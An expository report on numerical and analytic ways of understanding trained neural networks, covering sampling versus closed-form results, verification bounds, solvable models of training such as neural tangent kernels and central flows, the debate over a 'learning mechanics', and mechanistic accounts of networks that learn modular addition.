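# Numerical and analytic understanding of trained neural networks, and the reliability guarantees each can give

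## What is known about a trained network, and two ways of understanding it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". It consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fitted numbers, adds up the products, usually adds one more fitted number, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The fitted numbers are the network's weights. A common choice for the non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). With a single hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, the whole network is the formula

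y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ hold the added numbers. Deeper networks repeat the pattern. The non-linear step is essential, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, and without ReLU or something like it the extra layers would add nothing.

Training finds the weights. It starts from random ones and uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired outputs on a set of examples. At each step the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and moves every weight a little the opposite way:

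θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Suppose a toy network has one weight w and outputs wx, and the only training example has input x = 2 and target 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the squared error is 16 and the gradient is −16. A step size of 0.05 moves w to 1.8, and the squared error drops to 5.76. The same procedure trains large networks, updating up to trillions of weights at once.

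Anyone who has a trained network's weights has a complete description of the network, but that doesn't explain how it works. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that its makers can then inspect any number in it, yet nobody could say how it tells a cat from a dog. "How does it work?" is hard to answer partly because it combines three questions: what the network does on one input, what it does across a set or distribution of inputs, and why training produced these weights.

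### One input

One run of a network, called a forward pass, shows what the network does on one input, up to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Language models magnify these differences because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token feeds into the next forward pass. When two tokens score almost equally, an error in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and that can change all the text that follows.

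For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large language model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness off, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the software processes several requests together, and the number of requests in a group affects the order in which it adds numbers. When the engineers removed that dependence, all 1,000 answers matched.

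Rounding can have a large effect on test scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and group size. For one model that writes out long chains of reasoning, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format. The variation vanished in 32-bit arithmetic. Engineers can therefore reduce the effects of rounding by using more computing resources, so rounding does not fundamentally limit what we can learn from a forward pass.

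### Many inputs

Behaviour across many inputs is much harder to establish, partly because there are so many possible inputs. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. For the board game Go, Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable games at perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰, and remarked that ruling out half of the possible games is essentially useless because the number left is practically as large as before.

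The weights also act jointly, so nobody can add up their effects one at a time. On a given input, each ReLU either passes its total on or blocks it, depending on all the weights that feed into it. For any fixed pattern of passing and blocking, the network reduces to a weighted sum, which is easy to analyse, but 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰.

No known method avoids this difficulty for every network. One hard question is whether any input in some region leads to a particular output, for instance whether any slight change to a photograph turns "cat" into "dog". *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proved that this question is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A method that answered it quickly for every such network would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no such method is known.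 *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) showed that the question is still NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide. These theorems concern the hardest networks of each kind, so a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze.

Estimating a network's average behaviour is a separate problem. It is easy for networks with one hidden layer. For three hidden layers, Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025) proved in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* that no algorithm can improve on the convergence rate of random sampling for all networks, even when given every weight. Their proof assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a computer needs to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of short logical conditions. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute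 a weaker conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This also refutes the strong version, so the proof no longer establishes that the problem is hard.

The practical consequences are small so far. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many hardness results still hold in a marginally weaker form under an older conjecture that has not been refuted. *Fast quadrature of neural networks via #SAT* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2026) does use the advance to give a method that, for each fixed network, eventually converges faster than sampling. That point may be very far off, since according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), no algorithm of the new type gains on general problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

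Feischl and colleagues ran an existing solver on three tiny networks, each of which output zero except in one small region of its inputs. At similar running times, the solver was more accurate than sampling on two of the three. On one network with eight inputs, its error was 1.5 percent, against 48 percent for sampling. On the network with twelve inputs, runs of 134 million random inputs never hit the region, so sampling returned zero, while the solver came within 24 percent. On the third network, the solver's error was 46 percent, against 24 percent for sampling.

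### Why these weights

The history of a network's weights during training explains why training produced them, and every step of that history can be inspected. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of understanding a trained network to complexity rather than to any hidden equation.

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a trained network's weights may have no short description. A network that recognises everyday things has to store many facts about them that don't follow from any principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one in a famous song is red. As they noted in 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed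 versions. Their argument assumes that understanding requires compactness. It applies best to networks that must store many facts. Networks with simple tasks, or single aspects of a large network's behaviour, may still have short descriptions. The argument also has little bearing on whether someone can establish a fact about a network without understanding it, which is often what a user needs.

### One neuron, three calculations

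That possibility is why this report separates two ways of understanding. Analytic understanding is knowing why a network behaves as it does, through formulas or deductions from its structure or training. Its tidiest product is a closed form, an explicit formula that gives a quantity without simulation or sampling. Numerical understanding is knowing how a network behaves by computing its behavior on sampled inputs or over whole regions of inputs. The most familiar numerical method is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws inputs at random from an input distribution (the probabilities with which different inputs occur), runs the network on each, and averages the results.

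A single neuron is enough to show the difference. Let its output be ReLU(z), and let z follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. What is the average output? Negative values of z contribute nothing, so the average is the integral of zφ(z) from zero to infinity, where φ is the height of the bell curve. Since −φ(z) has derivative zφ(z), the integral equals φ(0):

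E[ReLU(z)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The same reasoning works for a bell curve with any mean μ and standard deviation σ. With Φ for the probability that a standard normal number falls below a given value, the average output is

σφ(μ/σ) + μΦ(μ/σ)

Frey and Hinton first reported this result for neural networks in 1999, according to *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024). When μ is zero, the formula reduces to σ/√(2π), so we can tell without running anything that doubling the spread of the inputs doubles the average output.

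Sampling estimates the same average by averaging many outputs. The output has a standard deviation of about 0.584, and the standard error of an average over n samples is that figure divided by √n, so 10,000 samples give roughly 0.399 with a standard error of about 0.006. Each additional correct decimal digit requires a hundred times as many samples. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, observed this rate in a network with twelve hidden neurons that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries. They derived exact formulas for the mean and variance of its output and compared them with sampling. When they used a thousand times as many samples, the sampling error in the mean fell by a factor of about 32, close to the square root of 1,000. They prefer formulas where they exist, because formulas are more accurate, easier to reproduce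 and more informative about where uncertainty comes from. Sampling has the large advantage of working on networks of any depth, while their exact formulas apply only to networks with one hidden layer.

Interval arithmetic takes a range of inputs and computes a range that must contain every output, without using probabilities. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) gives the rule for ReLU, which turns the interval from a to b into the interval from max(0, a) to max(0, b). If z lies between −3 and 3, the output therefore lies between 0 and 3. Proving this takes little computation, but it doesn't determine the average output, which could be anywhere in that range. The computed range can also be wider than necessary. If a second neuron computes ReLU(−z), the sum of the two outputs is the absolute value of z, which never exceeds 3. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as unrelated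 and returns a range from 0 to 6. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes this as trading precision for efficiency.

### Four kinds of result

Claims about larger networks mostly fall into four kinds, and the neuron supplies a small specimen of each.

The interval result is a worst-case guarantee, meaning that it holds for every input in a stated set, so an unlucky draw cannot make it wrong. It does not show how often the bad values occur, whether the bound is tight, or what happens outside the set. Here the proof does not cover the about 0.27 percent of draws from the bell curve that fall outside −3 to 3.

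A statistical guarantee bounds a network's failure rate on a given input distribution, with a stated confidence. If an output above 4 counts as a failure and 10,000 random inputs produce none, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.0003. (The true rate is about 0.00003.) The test does not show which inputs fail. The bound also no longer applies under distribution shift, when the inputs in use are distributed differently from those in testing. For example, if the mean of z moves from 0 to 2, the neuron fails on about one in every 44 inputs, which is about 76 times the bound.

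The closed form for one neuron's average output is a theorem, but such formulas seldom exist for networks with more layers. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that computing a network's expected loss exactly is typically intractable. Analysts then settle for an average-case estimate without a proof. A common shortcut is to treat the numbers entering each layer as if they followed a bell curve. If the neuron's output, minus 0.5, is fed into a second ReLU, the shortcut gives an average of 0.186, while the true value is 0.198. The estimate is close, but one cannot tell from the calculation that it is 6 percent too low. Even an exact average would not rule out large outputs on rare inputs, since the single neuron averages 0.399 but outputs 10 when z is 10.

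The final, qualitative explanation is that the neuron blocks negative inputs and passes positive ones, so its average output is positive although its average input is zero. This is true and, unlike the bounds, gives a reason for the positive average. It also predicts that shifting the inputs upward will raise the average. However, it does not give the size of the average or a limit on the output, and in a network with millions of neurons, an explanation of this kind does not show how much of the network's behaviour it accounts for.

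## Solvable mathematical models of training

Nobody can solve the training rule θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) for a realistic network, in the sense of writing down the weights at step t without running all the earlier steps. Theorists therefore simplify the problem by removing part of the network, making it infinitely large, or averaging over some of its motion until the equations become manageable. They then test whether real networks behave as the simplified equations predict.

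Much of this work replaces the separate steps of training with continuous motion. When the step size is small, the weights move almost as if they followed the equation

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

which theorists call gradient flow. Time t here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

### Networks without the non-linear step

Removing the ReLUs leaves a deep linear network, whose extra layers change how it learns even though they add nothing to what it can compute.

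The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by ab. Suppose the training data call for a product of s, so that the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient flow then gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)
db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other weight. Both a² and b² grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so their difference never changes, and weights that start equal stay equal. Now let u = ab. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). When a = b, the sum a² + b² is 2u, and so

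du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation for a population that grows until it runs out of room. Its solution, from a starting value u₀, is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s e²ˢᵗ / (e²ˢᵗ − 1 + s/u₀)

The product grows slowly at first, because its growth rate is proportional to its size. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.001, this happens at t ≈ 1.33 for a pattern of strength s = 3 and at t ≈ 3.45 for one of strength s = 1. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached only 1.4 percent of its final value.

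By contrast, a single weight w with loss ½(s − w)² obeys dw/dt = s − w. Starting from zero, it reaches s/2 at t ≈ 0.69 whatever the value of s. The second layer causes both the long plateau and the faster learning of strong patterns.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this result for linear networks of any size. They applied the singular value decomposition to the table of correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data. This splits the table into modes, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with some strength s. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one birds from fish. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the modes, the network learns each mode along its own S-curve,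 independently of the others.

Real networks start from random weights, which are not aligned with the modes in the data. Saxe and colleagues therefore simulated a linear network with small random starting weights, and a non-linear one with tanh neurons. The training set had 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 features generated by a branching process that imitates a family tree of categories. The formula approximated learning in both networks reasonably well, although competition between modes and the flattening of tanh delayed it somewhat. Saxe and colleagues warned that the agreement for the non-linear network probably depended on the task.

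Non-linear networks often show this ordering too, learning simple functions before complicated ones, as Simon and colleagues note in their survey of the field. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks also qualitatively reproduce the way infants' concepts split from broad categories into narrower ones. The review describes the gold standard as an exact solution for arbitrarily deep networks and arbitrarily structured data. Linear networks fall far short of that because they cannot represent most of the relationships that make deep learning useful.

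### Infinitely wide networks

It is also possible to keep the non-linear step and let the number of neurons in each hidden layer grow without limit. Suppose a network with output f(x) trains by gradient flow on examples xᵢ with targets yᵢ and squared-error loss. Its output on any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), and the gradients are taken with respect to the weights. K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far training on one input moves the output on another. The equation holds for finite networks too, but there it is of little help, because K changes whenever the weights do.

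Jacot and colleagues proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that this complication disappears at infinite width. With the usual scaling of the random starting weights, K converges to an explicit function and stays constant throughout training, which makes the equation linear and easy to solve. The error on the training examples splits into components, and each shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the matrix of K values. After one unit of time, a component with eigenvalue 10 has shrunk to about 0.005 percent of its original size, while one with eigenvalue 0.1 is still at about 90 percent. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) explains that the smallest eigenvalue determines how quickly the whole process converges.

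This solution gives the infinitely wide network's output for every input, including those outside the training set, at every moment of training. Theorists have also used it to predict the average error on new data, given the statistics of the inputs. A finite network follows the solution only approximately, and how closely depends on how much its kernel changes during training.

The two-weight network shows when that happens. Its kernel, for an input of 1, is a² + b². With s = 3 and both weights starting at about 0.03, the kernel grows from 0.002 to 6, a factor of 3,000, which produces the S-curve. If a starts at 10 and b at 0, the product again starts near zero, but b has to move only to about 0.3 and a barely moves, so the kernel goes only from 100 to 100.2. The error shrinks almost exactly as e^(−100t), with no plateau, and the network learns strong patterns no sooner than weak ones. The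 kernel also barely changes in a very wide network, because so many weights contribute that each moves by a negligible amount, even though together they change the output a great deal.

The theory leaves out much of what makes neural networks interesting, because when the weights hardly move, the hidden layers keep computing the random features they started with. Practical networks learn new internal features suited to the task, which changes their kernels. Theorists call the first kind of training "lazy" and the second "rich".

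Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 hidden neurons trained to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions that the three neurons used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Rich training still occurs at infinite width if the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width, but the equations are then no longer linear.

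Kernel theory tends to overestimate how much data a network needs, because a network that can find the relevant features needs fewer examples. The theory may still apply to some current practice, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a narrower task, is close to the lazy regime.

### The edge of stability and central flows

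Gradient flow assumes very small steps, but the steps used in practice are large enough for the difference to matter. On the loss ½Sx², which has constant curvature S, one gradient descent step of size η changes x to (1 − ηS)x. If S exceeds 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and moves farther from the minimum. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, and a curvature of 210 makes |x| grow by 10 percent at each step.

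The loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions, and its largest curvature is called its sharpness. When a network trains on the full set of examples, its sharpness typically hovers around 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This regime is called the edge of stability. It differs from the textbook account, which suggests that training works because the sharpness stays below 2/η. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a small image-recognition network trained with η = 0.01, which puts 2/η at 200. Around step 2,900 the sharpness rose above 200, the weights began to oscillate, and the loss went up. The sharpness then fell below 200 without any intervention, the oscillations died down, and the cycle began again. Over the long run the loss kept falling.

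The explanation lies in a term that optimization theory usually drops. Let w be the average position of the weights and x their displacement along the direction u of greatest curvature. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term drives the oscillation and averages to zero because x keeps changing sign. The last term accumulates because x² is never negative, and it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Larger oscillations therefore produce a stronger push back to stability.

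Cohen and colleagues averaged over the oscillations and obtained an equation for the smoothed path, which they call a central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Time now counts training steps, and σ² is the average of x². To find σ², they required the sharpness to stay at exactly 2/η once it gets there. When one direction is oscillating and gradient flow would push the sharpness higher, only one value does this:

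σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

where the angle brackets multiply two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. A more general version handles several oscillating directions at once.

The derivation is informal. It assumes that the oscillations are fast compared with everything else, ignores higher-order terms, and relies on the observation that sharpness levels off at 2/η. A computer still has to integrate the resulting equation, so the theory gives no closed form for the trained weights. Cohen and colleagues took four small steps of the flow for every step of training, and each required computing the largest curvatures of the loss and their gradients. Following the theory therefore takes much more computation than training the network. The theory is useful for explaining training, and in particular it makes clear that the step size both sets the speed of training and keeps the weights out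 of regions with sharpness above 2/η.

Cohen and colleagues tested central flows by running them alongside real training for six types of network, including convolutional networks and transformers, with two loss functions and three training methods. They kept the experiments small to limit computation. The image networks trained on 1,000 pictures from four classes, and the sequence networks learned to sort eight numbers between 1 and 4, usually from 1,000 examples. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights, while gradient flow drifted away once training reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve. When the weights oscillated in three directions, it predicted the average squared size of the oscillation in each, even though the individual oscillations looked erratic.

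The flow keeps the sharpness at 2/η by construction, so agreement on sharpness is only weak evidence for the theory. The flow's predictions of the size of the oscillations and the path of the weights are stronger evidence, because neither was built in.

The approximation gets worse as the step size grows, after large spikes in the loss, and with cross-entropy, the loss function that most classifiers and language models use. It is also less accurate when the network contains ReLUs, because the derivation assumes smooth functions. When Cohen and colleagues gradually replaced a smooth activation function with one very close to ReLU, the flow's weights drifted faster from those of the real network, but the flow still predicted the overall loss curve.

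Later work has filled some of the gaps. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the oscillations, which lets the sharpness rise and fall around the threshold as it does in practice. On a convolutional network, both this model and the central flow tracked real training, but they stayed closer to each other than to the real weights, which suggests that they share some error. The original central flows did not cover momentum (the use of a running average of past gradients), so they excluded Adam, the dominant training method. In May 2026, *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) stated that Adam still lacked a principled continuous-time model at realistic step sizes, and proposed one. In November, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) introduced central flows for Adam and a simpler momentum method.

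Randomness is a separate obstacle, because practical training computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear whether any deterministic equation describes the path around which such training fluctuates. Why sharpness tends to rise also remains unexplained, except in special cases such as deep linear networks.

### The case for a "learning mechanics"

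In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. Jacot and Cohen are among the 14 authors, so the paper partly assesses its authors' own research programme. Simon and colleagues group the evidence into five lines of work and compare each with a practice in physics.

| Line of work | Examples in deep learning | Parallels in physics |
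|---|---|---|
| Solvable special cases | Deep linear networks, kernel methods | Harmonic oscillator, hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Infinite width or depth | Infinitely many particles in a gas |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm |
| Study of system parameters | Effects of step size and width | Scaling analysis, ordered and chaotic regimes |
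| Universal phenomena | Similar internal representations in different models | Shared behaviour of different materials near a phase transition |

Scaling laws are the best-known empirical regularity. Within a family of networks, the loss on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. If the exponent for computation were 0.1, ten times the computation would cut the loss by about 21 percent. Developers use these laws to plan large training runs, but no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

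The study of system parameters has produced the clearest practical success. The best step size ordinarily changes with a network's width, so developers would have to search for it again at every scale. Analysis of rich training at infinite width led to the maximal update parameterization, a set of scaling rules that keeps the best step size nearly constant as width changes. Developers can then tune the step size on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

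Simon and colleagues point to image generators that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise despite having different designs. They take this universality as a sign that a simple explanation may exist. The extent of the similarity is less certain, since some of the apparent convergence between models depends on how researchers measure it.

The parallels with physics concern method and don't show that the theory will become as accurate as physics. The harmonic oscillator is widely useful in physics because almost any smooth system near a stable resting point behaves like one. No comparably general result yet shows how closely a deep linear network resembles a non-linear one. The use of infinite limits also lacks a general justification. Many theorists believe that practical networks are rough approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization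 Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. They say that a general benefit from finite size, unobtainable any other way, would refute the hypothesis.

In learning mechanics, Simon and colleagues prefer to predict average behaviour accurately rather than prove worst-case bounds, and to study aggregate statistics rather than individual weights. They have good reason, since networks perform much better than classical guarantees can explain, and they consider tracking individual weights in practical systems almost hopeless. They also admit that theory plays little role in everyday practice, and that no unified framework covers networks that are non-linear in both their inputs and their weights. They expect the eventual theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks.

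### Objections and replies

Researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without success, and a sceptic may reasonably infer that there is none to find. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning became successful only recently, that it now supplies plenty of phenomena to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This answers the claim that past failure is decisive, but a positive reason to expect success would have to come from the five lines of evidence.

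A harder problem is that solvable models differ greatly from large language models. *Position* (2026), an essay on research methods in machine learning, notes that theory often relies on simplified models and mathematical limits that depart from frontier systems. Simon and colleagues accept that theory will take a long time to reach language models. In the meantime, they hope for theories of single components, such as the rules for step sizes, that are useful without explaining the whole model.

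Other critics think the theory would answer the wrong question. Some think what matters is a model's high-level behaviour, and others think the data explain why deep learning works. Simon and colleagues answer the first group that learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, beneath a "biology" that identifies mechanisms inside trained networks and a "psychology" that studies their capabilities and goals. They answer the second group that a theory of data and a theory of learning are both necessary. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a blog post by a researcher who works in the area and likes the programme, says that its author has yet to find a satisfying theory of data. The researcher also doubts that low sharpness explains why networks perform well on new inputs, and suspects that it is a proxy for some deeper property. If so, even a perfect theory of sharpness would not explain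 that performance.

Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to do so alone, and expect human experts to stay involved. They add that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read. This last point is the strongest, because it holds even if AI systems make all the discoveries.

The most detailed published criticism is *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It argues that there is a stronger case for some theory than for a broad or useful one, and that the field has mostly explained already known phenomena. The author grants that the scaling rules for step sizes are an exception, but notes that one can also get them by experiment or from toy models. Engineers told the author that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models.

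The complaint about known phenomena is partly fair, since experimenters had seen learning plateaus and the edge of stability before theorists explained them. It is less fair to central flows, which yielded new numerical predictions that held up in many of the tests. In the comments, one reader argued that the failure of sophisticated theory to extend to language models suggests that the complexity lies in the data. The reviewer replied that researchers already knew by 2016 that the same networks can memorize random labels, so any theory of how they generalize must refer to what they are learning. The reviewer added that a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so data cannot be the full explanation either.

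The criticism in *Quick Paper Review* that matters most for reliability is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms inside a particular network, and no rigorous tool for auditing one. This follows from the choice to predict averages, which can hide rare large errors. For example, a mean squared error of 0.01 over 1,000 inputs may come from 999 perfect answers and one squared error of 10. A correct prediction of the loss curve therefore cannot establish that a given network is safe on a given input. The central-flow experiments include a mild example. When Cohen and colleagues raised the step size for a small convolutional network, the flow still matched the loss curve, but the flow's output on an arbitrary test image differed visibly from the real network's.

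## Exact accounts of particular trained networks

For a few small networks, researchers have gone beyond describing average behaviour and identified the algorithm each one uses. They wrote formulas for what each trained network computes and tested the formulas against the network.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Most of this work concerns modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add with modulus 113. It had one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The network quickly memorized its training examples, which made up 30 percent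 of the 12,769 possible input pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times, and then rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The finished network adds a and b in three steps. It first converts each number into a point on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb), sin(wb). The attention layer and the neurons then add the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

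cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The right answer scores highest, because w(a + b − c) is then a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1.

With a single frequency, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because the angle is 112/113 of a full turn. The network widens this gap by adding the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score 1.4.

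Nanda and colleagues supported this account with measurements and interventions. The table of weights that turns neuron outputs into scores consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55 percent of the table's size. The signals that those weights extracted from the neurons closely matched cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93 to 98 percent of their variance. Such patterns could still be irrelevant to the answers, so the team also intervened in the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while removing all frequencies except those five cut its loss by 70 percent. Blocking the ten directions that carry the waves raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give. However, 79 of the 512 neurons did not closely follow a formula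 with a single frequency.

The account also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each point in training if it could use only the five frequencies it ended up using. This measure began to improve long before accuracy on new pairs did. The network built the algorithm gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, then removed the memorized answers. But the team could define the measure only after analyzing the finished network, and they could not predict when accuracy on new pairs would jump.

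Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down the weights themselves, for a simpler network that squares its neurons' totals instead of applying ReLU. A neuron with frequency k has input weights cos(wa + α) and cos(wb + β), and its output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + γ). Squaring the sum of the two inputs produces the product

2cos(wa + α)cos(wb + β) = cos(w(a + b) + α + β) + cos(w(a − b) + α − β)

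The first term on the right contains the sum a + b. If α + β = γ, multiplying this term by the output weight gives ½cos(w(a + b − c)) plus a term whose phase varies from neuron to neuron. The terms in a + b − c add up across neurons, and the others tend to cancel because their phases are random. The formula therefore becomes more accurate as the network gets wider.

In Gromov's trained networks, α + β − γ clustered around zero, as the formula requires. The networks were also more accurate than the formula at the same width, because training produced phases that cancel better than random ones. Gromov had no formula for modular multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gave one, along with another for sums of many terms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since explained how two-layer networks arrive at such weights. Several frequencies compete within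 each neuron, and which one dominates depends on their initial sizes and phases.

### Several algorithms for one task

Networks that add equally well may do so differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the procedure above the clock algorithm and found a second one, the pizza algorithm, in networks whose attention always weighs the two inputs equally. These networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends on a + b, so the network can still work out the sum. The score becomes

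|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It creates a weakness when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre and doesn't identify their sum. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. Networks compensate by using several circles.

Zhong and colleagues could tell the algorithms apart because the score for the right answer depends on a − b in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm. When they isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75 percent. A formula can thus explain three-quarters of the variance and still describe the wrong algorithm. Networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other as width or attention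 strength changed, and some networks used neither.

Both accounts left a gap, because nobody had explained how the ReLU layer gets from the angle w(a + b)/2 to the angle w(a + b). Zhong and colleagues had only confirmed that it does, by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the layer in effect carries out numerical integration. Each neuron responds to the input with some phase φ, and its output weights have a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral with a known value:

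∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum missed the integral by 3 to 5 percent.

Yip and colleagues also explained why the pizza networks' overall scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula. The neurons carry weaker waves at twice their main frequency, and these make up for the weakness on opposite pairs. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, as the account requires. Yip and colleagues also criticized Gromov's evidence, because finding that the weights are roughly waves of a single frequency does not establish that the network uses the proposed formula.

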